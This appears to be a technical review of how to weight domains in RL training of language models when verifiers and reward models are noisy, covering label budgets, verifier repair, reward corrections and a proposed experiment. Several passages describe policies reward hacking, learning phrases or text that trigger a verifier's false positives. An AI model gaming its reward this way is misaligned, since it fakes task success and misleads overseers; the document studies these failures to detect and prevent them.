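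Experiments on a single domain could understate how far a noisy domain falls behind in a mixture, even when they seem to show that no correction is necessary. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (Hou, 2026), flipping 10% of verdicts lowered J to 0.8, yet a 1-billion-parameter model kept 91% of its accuracy gain with one random seed and 106% with another. Hou argues that two steps cancel the factor J: GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards, and the Adam optimizer, which rescales updates by their recent size. The division doesn't cancel J in general, because random flips shrink the gap in average reward between right and wrong responses without shrinking the spread of rewards in proportion. Adam can cancel a factor that applies to the whole update, but in a mixture it rescales the domains' combined update, so a domain with a low J still contributes less than the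 others.

The right weight also depends on a good estimate of J. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, prove that a relative error of at most δ, with probability 1 − η, requires no more than

2 × log(4/η) / (δ² × J²)

right responses and as many wrong ones. For a 20% error with 95% confidence, this comes to about 270 of each in mathematics and 1,185 in science. The bound covers the worst case, and a normal approximation gives about 130 of each for science. In their own experiments, they made the wrong responses by altering right ones, for instance by changing numbers, which may miss the mistakes that policies actually make.

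### When a low J calls for less weight

Suppose another science verifier accepts every right answer but also accepts 57% of wrong ones because they contain a certain phrase, so J is again 0.43. As the policy learns to use the phrase in every response, the false-positive rate rises toward 100% and J falls toward zero. A loss weight of 2.1 would make this happen in about half as many steps.

The table shows how the response depends on the kind of error.

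| Errors in the domain | Effect of more weight | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors, J above zero | Restores lost speed | Raise the weight toward 1/J |
| Rejections of right answers in one format | Mostly trains the formats that the verifier accepts | Fix the verifier |
| False positives that the policy can trigger | Speeds up reward hacking | Cap the weight and repair the reward |
| Reference answers that repeat the policy's own mistakes | Reinforces those mistakes | Correct the answers |
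| J at or below zero | Teaches nothing, or teaches wrong answers | Leave the domain out until the reward is repaired |

Gupta and Joshi point out that studies give practitioners conflicting advice. Some recommend the verifier with the highest J, while others recommend the one whose accepted answers are most often right. J is the better criterion when errors are random, but when the policy can exploit false positives, avoiding them matters more, even if the verifier then rejects many right answers.

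Trial runs can help set the cap. If several runs at weight 1 show no hacking for 400 steps, a 200-step run at a loss weight of 2 stays within roughly the range they covered, because doubling the loss weight acts much like doubling the number of steps. A weight on the reward alone needs a lower cap. In the earlier three-response example, such a weight helped at 1.5 but did harm at 3.

The cap also has to account for weights on hard prompts. *MaxRL with Imperfect Reward Signals on Countdown* (Budianu and Bejar) examines a method that multiplies a lone success among eight responses by 7, as DISCO's difficulty weight does, even if the verifier accepted that response by mistake.

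### Buying labels instead of adding weight

If a learned reward is unreliable because it was trained on few comparisons, the developer can collect more. Halving a standard error takes four times as many comparisons. In the earlier example, chemistry has 100 comparisons and would need 300 more, while chat has 10,000 and would need 30,000 more.

New labels can also make a weight safer. A reward weight of w multiplies the effect of every reward error on the policy by w, so keeping that effect constant takes w² times as many comparisons. Chemistry would need 900 comparisons for a weight of 3, and 10,000 for a weight of 10. Dividing a fixed labelling budget in proportion to the domain weights minimizes the sum of squared weighted errors. Developers who divide labels by prompt counts and then upweight the rare domains give the fewest labels to the most heavily weighted rewards.

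More labels don't correct a bias that the annotators share, such as a preference for longer answers. A few hundred labels may also be too few on their own, since the minimum in Gao and colleagues' experiments was about 2,000 comparisons. If so, the reward model would have to rely on what it learned in other domains to judge chemistry answers.

The choice of responses to label matters too. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chasing the Tail* that overoptimization depends mainly on errors among the highest-scoring responses, where the reward has to distinguish excellent from merely great. Suppose 1% of a policy's responses score 3 points above the rest. With β at 0.5, training raises their share to about 80%, so any errors in their scores have a large effect on the trained policy. But a random sample of 100 responses from the untrained policy would include only about one of them.

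Stronger models can supply examples of excellent responses, but a reward model trained directly on them may learn to reward the other models' style. *Chasing the Tail* instead has a language model compare great and varied responses to each prompt and write a rubric that distinguishes between them. This substantially reduced overoptimization in its experiments. The approach suits rare domains because it needs few examples from the policy itself, but it also needs a reliable judge to apply the rubric. Even a reliable judge can't make up for a poor rubric. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, a policy trained with a strong rubric judge lost to its own base model on 78.4% of prompts when other judges compared the responses without the rubric.

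### Targeted labels for 20% of problems

In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) study problems that initially have no reference answers. A common substitute is to reward the answer that most of the policy's responses give, but this reinforces the policy's frequent mistakes and eventually makes training collapse. The researchers therefore obtained true answers for 20% of the problems and compared ways of choosing which problems to label.

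The CARE method looks for problems where a true answer would change the update most. Suppose five of eight responses share a wrong answer, two are right, and one gives another wrong answer. Majority voting gives the right responses an advantage of −1.29, while the true answer gives them 1.73. Across all eight responses, the distance between the two sets of advantages is 5.3. It would be only 2.8 if no response were right, because the true answer would then only cancel the update. CARE can't calculate this distance before obtaining the true answer, so small classifiers predict it from features such as response length and how the answers are distributed. CARE keeps the majority answers that look most reliable, obtains true answers where the predicted distance is largest, and drops the remaining problems.

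The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics tests for three sizes of Qwen3 model.

| Source of the answers | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote only | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| 20% true answers, chosen at random | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
| 20% true answers, where votes were most divided | 22.5% | 31.5% | 36.9% |
| 20% true answers, where the actual distance was largest | 22.8% | 35.0% | 39.5% |
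| CARE, with 20% true answers | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
| All true answers | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

Labelling random problems didn't prevent collapse, whereas CARE came close to full supervision for two of the three models. CARE did better partly because it chose better problems to label, and partly because it dropped unreliable rewards, which needs no extra labels. Selecting problems by the actual distance, which requires knowing all the answers in advance, did worse than CARE because it kept the majority answers for all the unlabelled problems. The random method also improved when Wang and colleagues trained only on the labelled problems.

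CARE also multiplies the advantages from majority answers by their estimated reliability, so less reliable rewards get less weight. This is the opposite of weighting by 1/J, and it makes sense because majority-vote errors follow the policy's own mistakes. Wang and colleagues tested CARE on mathematics and logic separately, so it isn't clear how it would divide a labelling budget among the domains of a mixture.

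### Repairing the verifier

A small language model can recover some of the right answers that rule-based verifiers reject. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) found that 38.5% of 226,000 responses one such verifier had rejected were right. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model checks only rejected responses, so it adds only 6% to training time. It raised the average accuracy of two 7-billion-parameter policies from 51.8% to 54.5% and from 57.2% to 60.0%. Most of the gain came from problems whose answers are hard to verify, where accuracy rose by 10.0 and 6.4 points.

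A second check can also add false positives, and Gupta and Joshi note that TinyV's own false-positive rate is unreported. Suppose the science verifier with J = 0.43 accepts 1% of wrong answers, and a second verifier recovers 80% of the right answers the first rejects but accepts 5% of the wrong ones. J rises to 0.83, and science then needs only 1.1 times the weight of mathematics. But on hard problems where the policy is right 5% of the time, the share of rewards that go to wrong responses rises from 30% to 56%. If those wrong responses share a feature, the second verifier makes the domain easier to exploit even though it raises J.

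El Mansouri and colleagues leave the verifier alone and correct its rewards. Their corrected reward is

(observed reward − false-positive rate) / J

Subtracting the group mean removes the false-positive rate, so without division by the standard deviation, the correction only weights the reward by 1/J. With a reward model whose J was 0.59, the correction raised a small Llama model's accuracy on school mathematics from 52.5% to 59.2%. In programming, where J was 0.24, the gains were only 1.5 and 0.1 points. Each experiment used the same error rates for all prompts, and the paper left separate rates for different kinds of prompt to future work. A mixture of domains would need separate rates, because a single correction gives every domain the same extra weight.

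This correction fails when wrong reference answers match the policy's own mistakes. Suppose 20% of a domain's reference answers are wrong in this way. On those problems, the verifier rejects every right response and accepts, say, 40% of wrong ones, so J is −0.4. If the other problems have perfect rewards, the domain's average J is 0.72. Weighting the domain by 1/0.72 then makes the policy learn both the right answers and the mistakes faster.

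In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) replaced the reference answers for half of the training problems with a model's wrong answers. None of five modified algorithms, including one with a reward correction, did meaningfully better than ordinary GRPO, and all remained more than 3 points below training on correct answers. Zhu and Kang also examined 600 database-query problems and had to correct 372 of them. Models trained on the original versions were 5% to 12% less accurate than those trained on the corrected ones. For a small specialized domain, checking every reference answer may therefore be practical and help more than any choice of domain weight.

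Using a trusted verifier for some training steps can limit the damage from exploitable errors. Egashira and colleagues replaced their faulty verifier with an exact one at regular intervals. Doing this every 10 steps was enough to overcome most plateaus, but preventing collapse required it every 2 steps. In most cases, the policy still learned the trigger, and after that it learned only from the steps that used the exact verifier.

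A 500-step run with 256 responses per step would need 12,800 trusted verdicts at the lower frequency and 64,000 at the higher one. A domain with 4% of the responses would need about 500 or 2,600 of these, and tripling its sampling rate would nearly triple the number it needs. Experts could provide 500 verdicts, though nobody has tested whether so few would be enough.

Developers can also fix an exploit directly once they find it. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Li and colleagues, who retrained a judge on text that had fooled it. The average number of false positives during policy training fell from 655 to 42, and the runs no longer collapsed. A new search still found text that fooled the retrained judges 9% to 31% of the time, so a repaired domain needs further checks before it gets more weight.

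### What to measure in each domain

A developer should compare the training reward with a trusted score in every domain throughout the run. In Hou's experiments, when the training reward checked only the format of a response and validation used the same reward, the reported accuracy was close to 100%. An exact check gave 26.0% and 22.5% for the two runs.

The trusted score requires a sample of the policy's current responses, some that the verifier rewarded and some that it rejected. This invented example shows how to calculate the error rates from two such samples.

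| Measurement | Early check | Later check |
|---|---|---|
| Responses that the verifier rewards | 30% | 60% |
| Rewarded responses that are wrong | 10% | 40% |
| Rejected responses that are right | 20% | 20% |
| True accuracy | 41% | 44% |
| False-positive rate | 5% | 43% |
| False-negative rate | 34% | 18% |
| J | 0.61 | 0.39 |

The proxy reward has doubled while true accuracy has barely changed. A rule that set the weight to 1/J would raise it from 1.6 to 2.6, even though the increase in false positives is a reason to lower it. Developers should therefore track the two error rates separately. Reviewing 100 rewarded responses per check would usually reveal a rise from 5% to 15% in the share of those responses that are wrong, but not a rise from 5% to 8%.

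Divergence from the reference policy also needs to be measured separately for each domain. Rising divergence is more worrying when proxy reward rises too but the trusted score stays flat. Divergence alone doesn't indicate reward hacking, because legitimate learning also changes the policy. Gupta and Joshi advise against using the policy's entropy as a sign of healthy training.

Domain averages can still be too coarse for setting weights. Zhang calls them the wrong resolution for checking rewards, because false positives in programming were concentrated in a predictable minority of tasks. Gupta and Joshi report that 16 sample programs per task were enough to predict where the tests would produce false positives, and that repairing the 18 worst test suites removed about half of them. A developer could upweight the other tasks in such a domain while repairing the faulty test suites.

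### A crossed experiment

Repeating the earlier test of weights and faulty rewards at several levels of reward-data coverage would show whether upweighting does more harm where reward data are thin. Egashira's arithmetic problems could be the rare domain, with 5% of the prompts, and the rest could be other tasks that a program can check exactly. The program would label the comparisons used to train the reward models, so that the models differ only in coverage.

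| Reward in the rare domain | Weight 1 | Weight 3 | Weight 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, 100 comparisons | 10 runs | 10 runs | 10 runs |
| Reward model, 1,000 comparisons | 10 runs | 10 runs | 10 runs |
| Reward model, 10,000 comparisons | 10 runs | 10 runs | 10 runs |
| Exact reward | 10 runs | 10 runs | 10 runs |

With the exact-reward row as the control, the main result is the *interaction* between weight and coverage:

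(change in true accuracy from weight 1 to 10 with the exact reward) − (the same change with 100 comparisons)

A clearly positive interaction would mean that the weight does more harm, or less good, where coverage is thin. If accuracy has a standard deviation of 4 points between runs, the interaction's standard error with ten runs per cell is about 2.5 points. The experiment could easily detect a collapse in accuracy but might miss a 3-point loss.

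Each run needs a new set of comparisons and a new reward model trained on them. With only 100 comparisons, one reward model might overrate long answers and another short ones, so repeating policy training with a single reward model would show only the effects of that model's errors. The experimenter also has to give all rewards a similar spread, because a difference in scale would act as an additional weight.

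A positive interaction could still come from random errors, which lower the benefit of extra weight even without reward hacking. To check for hacking, the experimenter would look for a proxy reward that keeps rising while true accuracy falls, and for features that become more common among wrong responses. Plotting true accuracy against weight times steps would help separate faster training from the weight's other effects. If the curves for different weights coincide, the extra weight has only sped up training, and stopping earlier would avoid the extra harm.

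Two additions would make the results more useful for choosing weights. Repeating the experiment with the thinly covered domain as the most common one would separate the effect of few comparisons from that of few prompts. Increasing the comparisons from 100 to 400 in another set of runs, with the weight kept at 1, would show how the benefit of 300 more labels compares with that of extra weight. The experiment needs little compute at small scale. Hou's 20 or more training runs took about 100 GPU-hours in total, so at that rate the 120 runs in the table would take several hundred, or more if each run were longer.
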